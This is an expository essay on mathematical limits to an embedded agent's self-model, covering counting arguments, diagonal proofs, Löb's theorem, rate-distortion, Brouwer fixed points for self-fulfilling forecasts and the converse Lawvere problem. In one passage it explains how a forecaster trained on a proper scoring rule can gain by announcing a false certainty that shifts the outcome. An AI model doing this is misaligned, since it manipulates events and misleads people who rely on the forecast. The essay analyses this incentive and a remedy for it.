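# Which limits on self-modeling survive approximation and abstraction

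## What are the limits on a model that includes its own maker?

An embedded agent is part of the world it models and acts in. One example is a trader whose orders move the prices she is trying to forecast. If the agent's model covers the whole world, part of the model must describe the agent, and that part is its self-model. Self-models raise difficulties that models of the tides do not, because a self-model takes up space inside the agent it describes, the agent needs time to compute it, and its output can change what happens next.

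From the 1930s onwards, logicians, and later computer scientists, physicists and philosophers, turned these difficulties into proofs that certain kinds of self-model cannot exist. Most of the proofs concern self-models that are exact, complete and right in every case. Agents usually get by with much less. A relaxation weakens these requirements, for example by allowing errors or omissions of detail. A limit proved for the exact model may or may not hold for the relaxed one.

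### Agents outside and inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the subject with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for every candidate game he knows what any sequence of button presses would produce. He is not in the game, so he never has to think about himself.

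Emmy is inside the environment she wants to influence, so her choice is also a fact about that environment. Since she will take only one action, it is not obvious what it means for her to compare it with the others. She is also smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The textbook method of learning starts with a list of every way the world might be and removes the entries that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot use this method because she has no room for even one complete entry.

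Much of the standard theory of rational agents assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment *q*, gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program that computes *q*, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in all computable environments. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

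Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of the environment. These features overlap. For instance, an agent can rebuild itself because it has parts, and a large enough environment might contain copies of the agent, which would make it unclear where the agent's outputs end. They think the problems of Emmy, their embedded agent, differ in kind from those of Alexei, who is outside his environment, so a rough approximation to AIXI would not solve Emmy's problems.

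### Five strict limits

The simplest obstacle is size. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of one part of the survey, states it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." If an agent has *n* bits of memory and its world has at least one bit more, the agent has 2^*n* possible states and the world has at least 2^(*n*+1). At least two states of the world must then correspond to the same state of the agent, and the agent's model cannot distinguish them. The same argument applies to any finite agent's model of itself if that model is only one part of the agent.

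A second obstacle is that an agent may be able to read a prediction about itself and defy it. Suppose that a program A could forecast, for any program and any input, whether the output will be 0 or 1. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) uses A to build another program, R, which takes the code of a program *p*, runs A to forecast what *p* would output on its own code, and then outputs the other digit. When R is run on its own code, it outputs 1 if A forecasts 0 and 0 if A forecasts 1, so A cannot forecast this case correctly. Proofs of this form are called diagonal arguments because, in a table of all programs against all inputs, R flips the entries on the diagonal. Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt has the same form.

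Speed matters even where forecasting is possible in principle. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs that must answer yes or no within a time limit T, with silence counting as no. One can always forecast such a program by running it until the deadline. But if a method could forecast all of them within T steps, flipping its answers would produce another program that keeps to the limit. The method would have to forecast that program correctly too, which the diagonal argument rules out. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it forecasts, though the proof leaves room for shortcuts in particular cases.

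Three theorems of mathematical logic limit what a reasoner can prove about its own reasoning. Their proofs use variants of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true".

- By Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted. Adding axioms by any computable rule does not cure this, so long as the system stays consistent.
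- Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences, a result that Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, applies to observers who are part of the physical world they describe.
- Löb's theorem concerns trust. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", □(□P → P) → □P. A system that could vouch for its own proofs across the board could therefore prove anything at all, falsehoods included.

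The last limit concerns knowledge of the present rather than the future. An agent can be in a state without being in a position to know that it is. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it evolves deterministically or by chance. The basic idea is that anything the observer learns must be reflected in its own state, and several states of the whole system can leave that state exactly the same. Timothy Williamson's anti-luminosity argument reaches a related result in philosophy for conditions as ordinary as feeling cold.

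### A lamp that does the opposite of its forecast

The diagonal argument is easier to judge with a concrete example, a machine that has one lamp and a slot for a card. At noon, a forecaster inserts a card marked ON or OFF to predict whether the lamp will be on at 12:01. The machine is wired so that an ON card keeps the lamp dark and an OFF card lights it.

Both forecasts fail. If the card reads ON, the lamp is off. If it reads OFF, the lamp is on. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the situation as a pair of equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. Success requires P = A, the machine guarantees A = not-P, and together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. (Written as arithmetic, P = 1 − P does have one, namely ½, but there is no such card. Probabilistic forecasts start from that gap.)

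Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that one can program any system that computes a two-valued function to behave this way, and that it can obey Newton's laws throughout. Even with all the information about the past and unlimited time and computing power, the forecaster cannot correctly predict what the machine will do if it must reveal its forecast to the machine. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives limits of this general sort solely from the fact that the predicting device is part of the universe it makes predictions about, without assuming anything about the laws of physics.

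The lamp's behaviour can still be known. If everybody knows that a forecaster who finds no consistent answer inserts OFF by default, then everybody, including the forecaster, knows that the lamp will be on. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the forecaster can know what will happen and still be unable to put the right answer on the card, because doing so would change what happens.

The forecaster can also write a second forecast and seal it in an envelope. If the card in the slot reads OFF and the paper in the envelope reads ON, the lamp comes on and the sealed forecast is correct. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* gives three conditions for the clash: the forecaster makes a prediction about the device, the device receives that prediction as input, and the device does not malfunction. If any one of these is missing, a perfect forecaster can coexist with the device.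 The sealed forecast fails the second condition because the device never receives it.

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations and unknowns. The laws and initial state of a deterministic world already fix both P and A. Requiring P = A adds a third equation for the two unknowns, and that equation may not hold. A forecaster outside the world also adds a third equation, but it brings a third unknown, its own prediction P*, which it can set equal to A.

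An ordinary envelope may not be secure enough, however. In Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the puzzle, nobody shows the machine the forecast. The machine has the same information and predictive ability as the forecaster, so it works out the forecast for itself and then does the opposite. Sealing the paper does not help if the machine can compute what is written on it, because its action can still depend on the forecast. This is a serious worry for an agent that forecasts itself, since the same system produces both the forecast and the decision. The nearest thing to an envelope would be a part of the agent that its decision-making does not consult and cannot reproduce.

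Forecasting also doesn't fail merely because the machine's behaviour depends on the forecast. If the machine is rewired to obey the card, either forecast comes true. The original wiring defeats the forecaster because it has no fixed point. A fixed point is a value that a function maps to itself, which here would be a forecast that remains true after the machine reacts to it. Gödel seems to have thought that this reasoning settles the matter for people. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes notes by Rudy Rucker, according to which Gödel held that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could act to negate it, and that therefore no mischievous person will ever learn it.

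### Asking for less

The lamp machine defeats a forecaster who must name the outcome exactly, in advance, to the machine's face. There are several ways to ask for less, for this limit and for the other four:

- tolerated error, where the self-model may be wrong by some stated amount;
- probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that the lamp will be on;
- coarse variables, which replace a detailed state by a summary that many detailed states share, as a temperature does for the motions of molecules;
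- bounded time or proof length, where one asks only what the agent will do within a million steps, or what it can prove in a million symbols;
- most cases instead of all;
- convergence in the limit, where the forecasts become accurate eventually but nobody can say by when;
- policies instead of states, where the model gives the rule that maps each history of observations and actions to an action (or to probabilities of actions) and ignores the agent's momentary condition;
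- models that leave parts open, and make no claim about, for example, the agent's own next action.

These relaxations do not all help equally. A forecaster can know the lamp machine's one-line policy perfectly and still insert the wrong card every time. Requiring correct forecasts only in most cases gives a less clear-cut result. Lloyd reports that Turing's argument extends to forecasters that may sometimes be wrong. Any given algorithm must still fail some fraction of the time, but better algorithms can reduce that fraction. The relaxations can also be combined. Reflective oracles, for instance, are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device, and they avoid contradiction by randomising in borderline cases.

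For each limit and each relaxation there are three possible verdicts. A limit survives if the relaxed task is still impossible. For example, the limit on revealed forecasts survives when the forecaster's measurements are imprecise. A forecaster who cannot measure the world finely enough to foresee the lamp has no forecast for the machine to contradict, but Dorst replies that one could build a device whose output depends only on whether a lever lies within a certain range. Rough data are then enough to determine what the device will do, and the revealed forecast fails as before.

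A limit weakens if the impossible task becomes possible with a measurable amount of computation. No algorithm can forecast every program when the programs have no deadline. An algorithm can do so if they have a deadline of T steps, though it needs more than T steps to forecast some of them. Lloyd cites a result of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showing that, for the flipped program, the number of steps needed grows no faster than T².

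A limit on self-modeling no longer applies when the task is relaxed to one the agent can do. No finite system can contain a full copy of itself as a proper part, but it can contain the rules by which it runs. Calude and colleagues explain that a finite system can hold an algorithmic description of itself, much as an organism carries DNA, and can use the description to simulate itself. Following John von Neumann, they add that the system may need to receive this description from outside, because in general it cannot obtain one by inspecting itself. Even with the description, a system cannot always simulate itself faster than it runs. Of all the programs that make a universal computer produce a given output, one is the fastest, and the simulation would have to outrun even that one.

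## Does the size limit remain when details may be dropped?

The size limit comes from a counting argument. An agent has fewer possible states than the world that contains it, so its model cannot have a different state for each state of the world.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the model has a separate entry for every conceivable state of the world. An agent only has to describe the particular world it lives in. If that world is regular, a short description may specify it exactly and fit inside the agent.

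### Exact models of regular worlds

A world of a million cells, each black or white, has 2^1,000,000 conceivable states. But if an agent occupies 10,000 of those cells and the colours alternate everywhere else, one sentence describes everything outside the agent. The agent's own cells seem harder to describe, since the agent would apparently need all 10,000 of them to do it.

It doesn't, because its program can be a quine, a program that outputs its own text. The usual construction has a block of data and a block of instructions, and the data encode the instructions. When the program runs, it decodes the data to print the instructions and then copies the data as they stand. The same data do two jobs, so the program needs no second copy of itself. Given the number of any cell in the world, such an agent can work out the colour, even if the cell is one of its own. (The answer describes the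 agent as it was before the question arrived, since working out an answer changes its scratch memory.)

One objector in an online discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's survey argued that an agent inside the world can still have an exact model of it. Suppose the agent is a program A, the world is a program W, and W contains A′, a differently written program that behaves identically to A. A′ cannot contain the whole text of W, but A can. Whether the agent is smaller than the world therefore depends on which version of the agent one measures. This seems right, though the model is exact only about behaviour, because A and A′ may store different bits in their memories, and W describes those of A′.

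MIRI's web version of the survey includes a related concession that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. This is a limit on time rather than size, because a short program can pass through enormous states, and the agent may need a very long time to find out which one the program has reached.

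An agent can very rarely count on a short description if all conceivable worlds are equally likely. There are fewer than 2^(*N*−20) descriptions shorter than *N* − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the *N*-bit states has a description that saves more than 20 bits. But nobody has shown that agents live in worlds drawn at random from all conceivable ones, and counting descriptions cannot establish whether a given world is regular enough to have a short one.

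### The price of an approximate model

Suppose the agent has to describe 1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin. The tosses have no regularity to exploit, so an exact description takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose the description may be wrong about up to 110 of the tosses, or 11 per cent.

The counting argument still works, with one change. Two states may now share an entry in the model if the entry is close enough to both. Each entry is a string of 1,000 bits, and it will do for every string that differs from it in at most 110 places. There are at most 2^(1000·*H*(0.11)) such strings, where *H* is the binary entropy:

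*H*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*)

*H*(0.11) is almost exactly ½, so one entry covers at most about 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings. The model therefore needs at least about 2^500 entries, and picking one takes at least about 500 bits. In general, if a fraction *D* of *n* fair bits may be wrong, with *D* at most one half, describing them takes *n*(1 − *H*(*D*)) bits.

This is the simplest case of rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how short a description can be for a given amount of error. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory, also proved that the length of descriptions can come arbitrarily close to the formula when *n* is large. For 1,000 bits, a guarantee that covers every possible string requires slightly more, between 505 and 515 bits.

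Allowing even a few errors makes the description noticeably shorter. If 1 per cent of the bits may be wrong, the required length falls from 1,000 bits to 919, so allowing ten errors shortens it by 81 bits. The reduction is larger than ten because the description does not have to reveal where the errors are. With 5 per cent wrong, the required length is 714 bits, and with 25 per cent it is 189. At 50 per cent no description is needed, because the agent could do as well by tossing coins.

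Leaving details out is a poor way to get this saving. An agent that stored 780 of the bits and guessed the other 220 would get about 110 wrong. That is the same error rate as before, but it takes 280 more bits of memory. Spreading the errors over the whole string uses less memory, unless the agent knows which details it can do without. If it needs only the number of heads, there are 1,001 possible answers, so 10 bits are enough to record the number exactly.

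Tolerating error weakens the size limit to an overhead that grows in proportion to *n*, while modeling only a coarse variable, such as the number of heads, removes the limit.

### Does the model have to pay for itself?

In the sum above, the 1,000 bits lie outside the model. But a self-model is part of the agent it describes, so its own bits would seem to need describing too, then the description of those bits, and so on.

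The regress does not increase the number of bits the self-model needs. When the model is up to date, the bits it describes determine its own bits, so these add no further possibilities. The agent can also read them directly. An agent with 1,500 bits can therefore use 500 to describe the other 1,000, and its picture of all 1,500 will be wrong in at most about 110 places. The self-model then takes up a third of the agent. If the agent allows no errors, the model takes up half, with one half of the memory copying the other. These shares stay the same however large the agent is.

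A perfect mirror is consistent with the counting argument, because the argument also covers states in which the mirror is wrong. If a stray particle flips a bit in the original half and leaves the mirror unchanged, an agent that knows itself only through the mirror can't notice the error, so it has no guarantee that the mirror is accurate.

The formula also leaves out the space and time used by the program that generates the code. The agent needs such a program because no physical memory could hold a plain list of 2^500 entries. Codes that a short program can generate do exist, and they come close to the formula for long strings.

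### What an observer inside the system cannot distinguish

Breuer's 1995 theorem is a version of the size limit for physical measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics*, Breuer considers an apparatus that is part of the system it measures. The measurement leaves the apparatus in some state, such as a needle pointing to 21. His proof maps each set of apparatus states to the set of whole-system states compatible with those apparatus states. He shows that, under reasonable assumptions, no such map distinguishes all states of the system.

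The observer confuses two states of the whole system when both leave the observer in the same state. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes this confusion, in classical physics, to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

This also means that the observer can still measure a quantity if it has the same value in all the states that the observer cannot tell apart. For example, a thermometer in a sealed room, with a scale of a hundred marks, cannot register the position of a particular molecule, because the molecule could be almost anywhere without moving the needle. But it can register the room's temperature to the nearest degree, and even its own temperature, which equals the room's once the two are in equilibrium. To be measurable, a quantity must also have no more values than the observer has states, and some physical process must make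 the observer's state follow the quantity.

Breuer's limit therefore survives for the complete state, but it doesn't stop an observer from knowing coarse facts about a system that contains it.

In quantum theory, two entangled systems have correlations that show up only when someone measures both. Breuer's theorem implies that an observer cannot measure all such correlations between itself and something outside it. A second apparatus outside both can measure them, but no apparatus is outside the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louis Crane and Lee Smolin conclude that physicists must divide the universe in two and describe what one part can observe of the other.

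*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves another theorem of this kind. It derives severe restrictions on self-observation, self-representation and self-control from a generic model of physical interaction.

Some coarse facts are out of reach for a reason unrelated to size. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that every observer has certain classical properties that it cannot observe perfectly. A property is classical in this sense if a yes-or-no test for it has a predetermined answer. The answer fits in one bit, so more memory would not help. The argument depends on the observer's ability to swap the roles of yes and no, much as the lamp machine swaps ON and OFF. It rules out only perfect observation, which must give the right answer whatever state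 the observed system is in.

### An agent in a world without edges

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than the agent. Researchers usually build this into their experiments by hand, for instance by capping the agent's memory. Adding memory helps an agent in a world of fixed size. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead derives the constraint from the agent being embedded in its world.

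Their agent exists in what they call a universal-local environment, which can simulate any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere. Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite-state machine built from a finite patch of the grid. It reads inputs at its boundary, updates its internal state and produces outputs.

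The patch has finite capacity, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent cannot produce some patterns of input and output. Without outside input, for example, it must eventually return to an earlier state and start repeating. Enlarging the patch doesn't remove this limit, because the patch is still finite and the grid is infinite.

This is a limit on what the agent can do across everything such a world might contain, but a particular world can be far simpler. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally for ever. A grid that is empty except for one glider is infinite, but one sentence can describe its whole history.

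The paper's main theorem concerns interactivity, defined as the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's future behaviour minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given the agent's past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues show that, for an agent of capacity *C*, the highest achievable interactivity lies between α*C* and *C*, up to constants, where α is a fraction below 1. For the upper bound, they reason that the agent's behaviour cannot be more complex than the agent, because the agent generates it. That step is safest when the agent produces the whole sequence, since inputs from outside could be more complex than the agent.

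This limit comes mostly from a lack of memory, since an agent outside the grid with the same number of states would also be unable to produce most patterns. But embedding adds two constraints that extra memory would not remove. An agent made of cells has a minimum size, so it cannot read and write arbitrarily small parts of its world. And one step of the agent may take many steps of the grid, so it generally cannot keep up with the world in full detail.

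When an agent predicts itself, more capacity lets it predict more, but also lets it behave in more complicated ways, which gives it more to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues note that the agent can devote only a fraction of its capacity to predicting itself, since it also has to choose actions and update its state. An agent that always does the same thing avoids the problem, because it can predict itself perfectly with almost no memory. The constraint matters here because the agent's objective is interactivity, which rewards complexity as well as predictability. For the same reason, an agent with this objective does worse if it ever stops learning.

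Their experiment has no outside world, so the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chooses each action based on the last one, while a linear predictor learns to forecast future actions. Training rewards the network for actions that the predictor forecasts well if the predictor keeps learning but badly if it stops.

Deep linear networks kept this up, and their actions resembled a slowly changing wave. They did slightly better when made wider and much better when made deeper. Deep networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. A shortage of capacity probably doesn't explain the collapse, since nonlinear networks can represent more than linear ones of the same shape. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that it resembles loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at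 learning anything new after long training.

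## Can a prediction stay true after the predicted agent hears it?

No forecast shown to the lamp machine can come true, because the only possible cards are ON and OFF, and the machine always sets the lamp to the opposite of the card. Suppose instead that the forecast can be any number from 0 to 1, and that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the agent's reaction. Then at least one forecast will come true even if the agent hears it.

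### The step that diagonal arguments share

Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (1969, reprinted 2006) offers a single theorem that covers the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski. The paper uses category theory, but a table is enough to explain the idea. Suppose every agent in some collection gives an answer about every agent, including itself. Let *e*(*x*)(*y*) be agent *x*'s answer about agent *y*, so that each agent's answers form one row of the table. Suppose also that the table is complete, meaning that every possible way of assigning answers to agents is some agent's row.

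Now take any function *f* that turns answers into answers. One way of assigning answers is to look up what each agent *x* answers about itself and apply *f* to it. Because the table is complete, some agent *a* has exactly this row. Its answer about itself then satisfies

*e*(*a*)(*a*) = *f*(*e*(*a*)(*a*))

so *f* has a fixed point. Bauer and Hanson (2024), in *The Countable Reals*, fit the whole proof into one line.

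If the answers are 0 and 1 and *f* swaps them, *f* has no fixed point, so the table cannot be complete. The theorem produces impossibility results in this way, but it also has constructive uses. Its corollaries include the existence of quines, such as the one that lets a small agent describe itself (McCallum 2020, *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*).

A diagonal argument therefore requires a function on answers that has no fixed point, such as negation on {0, 1}. On the interval from 0 to 1, the natural counterpart of negation is 1 − *p*, which has a fixed point at ½. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that every continuous function from this interval to itself has a fixed point. The graph of such a function starts on or above the diagonal line where output equals input, since its value at 0 is at least 0, and ends on or below it, since its value at 1 is at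 most 1. The function has no jumps, so its graph must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's full theorem covers closed balls in any finite number of dimensions, so it also applies to forecasts made of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties.

The shape of the set of answers matters as much as continuity. Suppose the answers are compass bearings, and an agent always turns to face 90 degrees clockwise of the forecast bearing. Its reaction is continuous, yet every forecast is wrong. Brouwer's theorem does not rule this out, because a circle is not a ball. A forecaster can again avoid the problem by giving probabilities for the bearings. If she forecasts that all bearings are equally likely, and the agent draws a bearing from her forecast and adds 90 degrees, all bearings are still equally likely, so her forecast is correct.

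### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists and sociologists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to artificial agents. An election forecast can produce a bandwagon effect, in which some voters switch to the expected winner, or an underdog effect, in which some switch to the expected loser. In 1954 Herbert Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to argue that a published forecast can be right even if it shifts the vote. Grunberg and Modigliani separately used the theorem in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) to make the same case for public forecasts in the social sciences generally.

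Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, and her actual share is then 0.8 − 0.5*p* because more of her supporters stay at home when the forecast is higher. If the newspaper prints 80 per cent, she gets 40, and if it prints 40, she gets 60. But a forecast of about 53.3 per cent comes true, because *p* = 0.8/1.5 solves the equation *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

To solve the equation, the newspaper has to know how voters react. If the election could be repeated, the newspaper could instead find the answer by trial and error, printing each result as the next forecast. The forecasts would run 80, 40, 60, 50, 55, 52.5, with the distance from the fixed point halving each time. But trial and error does not always work. If the actual share is 1 − *p*, the fixed point is one half, but a newspaper that starts at 80 per cent will alternate between 80 and 20 forever. Brouwer's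 theorem guarantees that a true forecast exists but does not provide a way to find it.

### An agent with a sharp threshold

Suppose a forecast gives probability *p* that a single agent will act, and the agent acts exactly when *p* is below ½. If *p* is below ½, the agent is certain to act, so the correct forecast was 1. If *p* is ½ or above, the agent is certain not to act, so the correct forecast was 0. No forecast is right, so allowing probabilities on the card doesn't help here. The reaction jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold, so its graph goes from above the diagonal line to below it without touching it.

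Such thresholds arise whenever an agent picks the better of two options. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins differ. If she knows that her opponent expects her to play heads with probability *p* and will play the side he thinks likelier, her best choice switches from heads to tails as *p* rises past ½. Wanting to win is therefore enough to make her act against his forecast.

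The fixed point returns if the agent reads the forecast imperfectly. Suppose it misreads *p* by a random amount, equally likely to be anything up to 0.05 in either direction, and acts if the number it sees is below ½. Its probability of acting then falls linearly from 1 at *p* = 0.45 to 0 at *p* = 0.55, and the forecast *p* = ½ is correct. A correct forecast exists however small the misreading is, but the forecaster has to be more precise as the agent's reading improves. With errors of up to 0.05, a forecast of 0.51 lowers the true probability to 0.4, and the forecaster must publish a number within about 0.0009 of ½ to be right to within one percentage point. If the agent misreads by at most 0.0005, the number must be within about 0.00001 of ½.

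The agent can also create the fixed point itself by tossing a fair coin when *p* is exactly ½ and keeping its sharp rule everywhere else. Reflective oracles rely on this kind of randomisation. But an agent that reads the forecast exactly and refuses to randomise still defeats every forecast it hears.

### Votes come in whole numbers

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used a continuous variable. An electorate of 1,000 can produce only 1,001 results, and Brouwer's theorem does not apply to a finite set of results.

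The newspaper example shows that the objection is mathematically correct. Suppose there are 1,000 voters, the newspaper forecasts a whole number of votes *k*, and the result is 800 − 0.5*k*, with halves rounded up. A forecast of 533 votes produces 534, and a forecast of 534 produces 533. Every other forecast is also wrong, so the newspaper cannot be exactly right.

The forecast can be wrong by only one vote, though. Simon replied to Aubert by defending the continuous variable as an approximation, and the small error supports him. Suppose that changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than *m* votes. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1,000, the result minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. This difference changes by at most *m* + 1 at each one-vote step, so some forecast is wrong by at most (*m* + 1)/2 votes. In the example, *m* is 1, so some forecast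 is wrong by at most one vote in a thousand.

This defence fails for a forecast about a single agent. An agent that either acts or doesn't is like an election with one voter, where an error of one vote is the largest possible error. Simon's approximation needs many people with different thresholds, so that only a few change their minds at a time. For a single agent, continuity has to come from another source, such as noise or deliberate randomisation.

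Critics of the proof also argued that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about elections, even facts about what is possible, and that the proof was redundant because published election forecasts had already come true. The first objection seems right about any particular election, since someone has to check whether the voters' reaction is close to continuous. But the proof was not redundant, because past successes might all have come from elections in which few people took notice of the forecast, and Simon's argument also covers strong reactions.

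Continuity can also be hard to secure in a more realistic model. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, revisited Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even in otherwise well-behaved economies. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that accurate prediction is always possible and computationally efficient, however the predictions influence events. It reaches this much more favourable answer by using a different standard of accuracy, a statistical one related to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

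### More than one true forecast

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. Suppose that a newspaper forecasts the share *p* of depositors who will empty their accounts at a bank, and that the share who then do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent would all come true. The 50 per cent forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 40 per cent leads to about 35 per cent withdrawing, and one of 60 per cent leads to about 65. A newspaper that started anywhere other than 50 per cent and kept revising its forecast to match the last result would drift towards 0 or 100.

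The newspaper can therefore save the bank or ruin it and be accurate either way, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which prediction it should print. An agent that predicts itself can face the same problem. If it will do something exactly when it expects to, it will be right whether it expects to act or expects not to, so it can't choose between the two expectations by asking which is true.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains why a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may not end up at a fixed point. A proper scoring rule gives honest probabilities the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, the forecaster can also improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

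Suppose that an event happens with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p* once the forecast *p* is public, and that the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). The only fixed point, and so the only true forecast, is ½, where the penalty is always 0.25. If the forecaster announces 1 instead, the event happens 80 per cent of the time and the average penalty is 0.2. A forecaster that only minimizes its expected penalty will therefore announce a false certainty rather than the true forecast, which has the highest expected penalty of any forecast.

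Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a remedy: train the forecaster as if its forecast had no effect on the outcome. In the example, this forecaster would keep moving its forecast towards the probability that its last forecast produced. Starting from 1, it would go to 0.8, then 0.68, then 0.608, and so on towards ½. If there were several fixed points, where it ended up would depend on where it started.

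The choice of fixed point also cannot always vary continuously with the reaction. *Homotopies and the universal fixed point property* (Szymik 2012) studies this continuity requirement and finds that it imposes serious restrictions. For example, suppose the reaction adds a small amount *t* to the forecast, with results above 1 cut to 1 and results below 0 raised to 0. The only true forecast is 1 if *t* is positive, however small, and 0 if *t* is negative. As *t* passes through zero, the true forecast must jump between 0 and 1, although the reaction has hardly changed.

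### The converse Lawvere problem

Brouwer's theorem blocks the usual proof that a complete table of agents is impossible, but it doesn't construct the table. In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) imagines agents that read one another's source code and then play a prisoner's dilemma, each cooperating with some probability. Let *X* be the topological space of all these agents, where the topology describes which agents are close to each other. A policy is a continuous function that gives a probability of cooperating with each agent in *X*, and [0,1]^*X* is the space of all policies. Garrabrant asks whether some *X* has a continuous map onto [0,1]^*X*, and calls this the converse Lawvere problem. "Continuous" means that similar agents have similar policies, and "onto" means that every policy belongs to some agent.

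Such a space would contain an agent for every continuous way of reacting to other agents. Garrabrant shows that, under a slightly stronger condition, it would contain FairBot, which cooperates with the same probability that its opponent cooperates with it, and UnfairBot, which cooperates with 1 minus that probability. If each had to cooperate or defect with certainty, pairing them would create a paradox, much like the lamp machine and its forecaster. Because they can act with probabilities in between, both cooperate half the time. Garrabrant warns that these claims might be vacuous, since the space might not exist.

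Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* shows that a complete table can be impossible for reasons unrelated to negation. In its two-answer case, the answers are 0 and 1, with 0 ranked below 1, and functions must preserve the ranking. This excludes negation, which reverses the ranking. The three remaining functions, the identity and the two constant functions, all have fixed points, so Lawvere's theorem produces no contradiction. Trimble nevertheless proves that no ordered collection *Y* has a ranking-preserving map onto all the ranking-preserving functions from *Y* to the two answers. Soto-Andrade and Varela had been more hopeful in *Self-reference and fixed points* (1984), where they conjectured that any structure with the fixed-point property sits inside a larger one that can represent functions on itself.

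One version of the problem has a negative answer for agents with limited resources. Suppose that a distance is defined between any two agents, and that any given precision in the output requires only a fixed precision in the inputs, the same for all agents (uniform continuity). For each output precision, the same input precision is then enough for every row of the table. If pairs of agents can be arbitrarily close together, one can construct a policy that is uniformly continuous but needs more precise inputs than any row does, so no agent in the table has it. If there is a minimum distance between agents, every policy is uniformly continuous, including those that jump between 0 and 1, so the ordinary diagonal argument applies.

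There is also no *X* whose agents match policies one to one with continuity in both directions. If there were, Lawvere's proof would give a fixed point for every reaction, and the fixed point would vary continuously with the reaction. The example of adding *t* to the forecast shows that fixed points can't always be chosen continuously.

In a 2020 preprint, McCallum claims to settle the original problem in the negative by proving, from the standard axioms of set theory, that no topological space *X* maps continuously onto [0,1]^*X* under any suitable topology. He reasons that Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point explicitly, whereas no general procedure constructs the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem, so the map would have to encode information that it cannot contain. The proof takes one dense paragraph, and nobody appears to have published an independent check. In the discussion under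 McCallum's announcement, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, Alex Mennen corrected a side claim about computational complexity but did not dispute the main result. The problem is probably best treated as answered in the negative, subject to confirmation.

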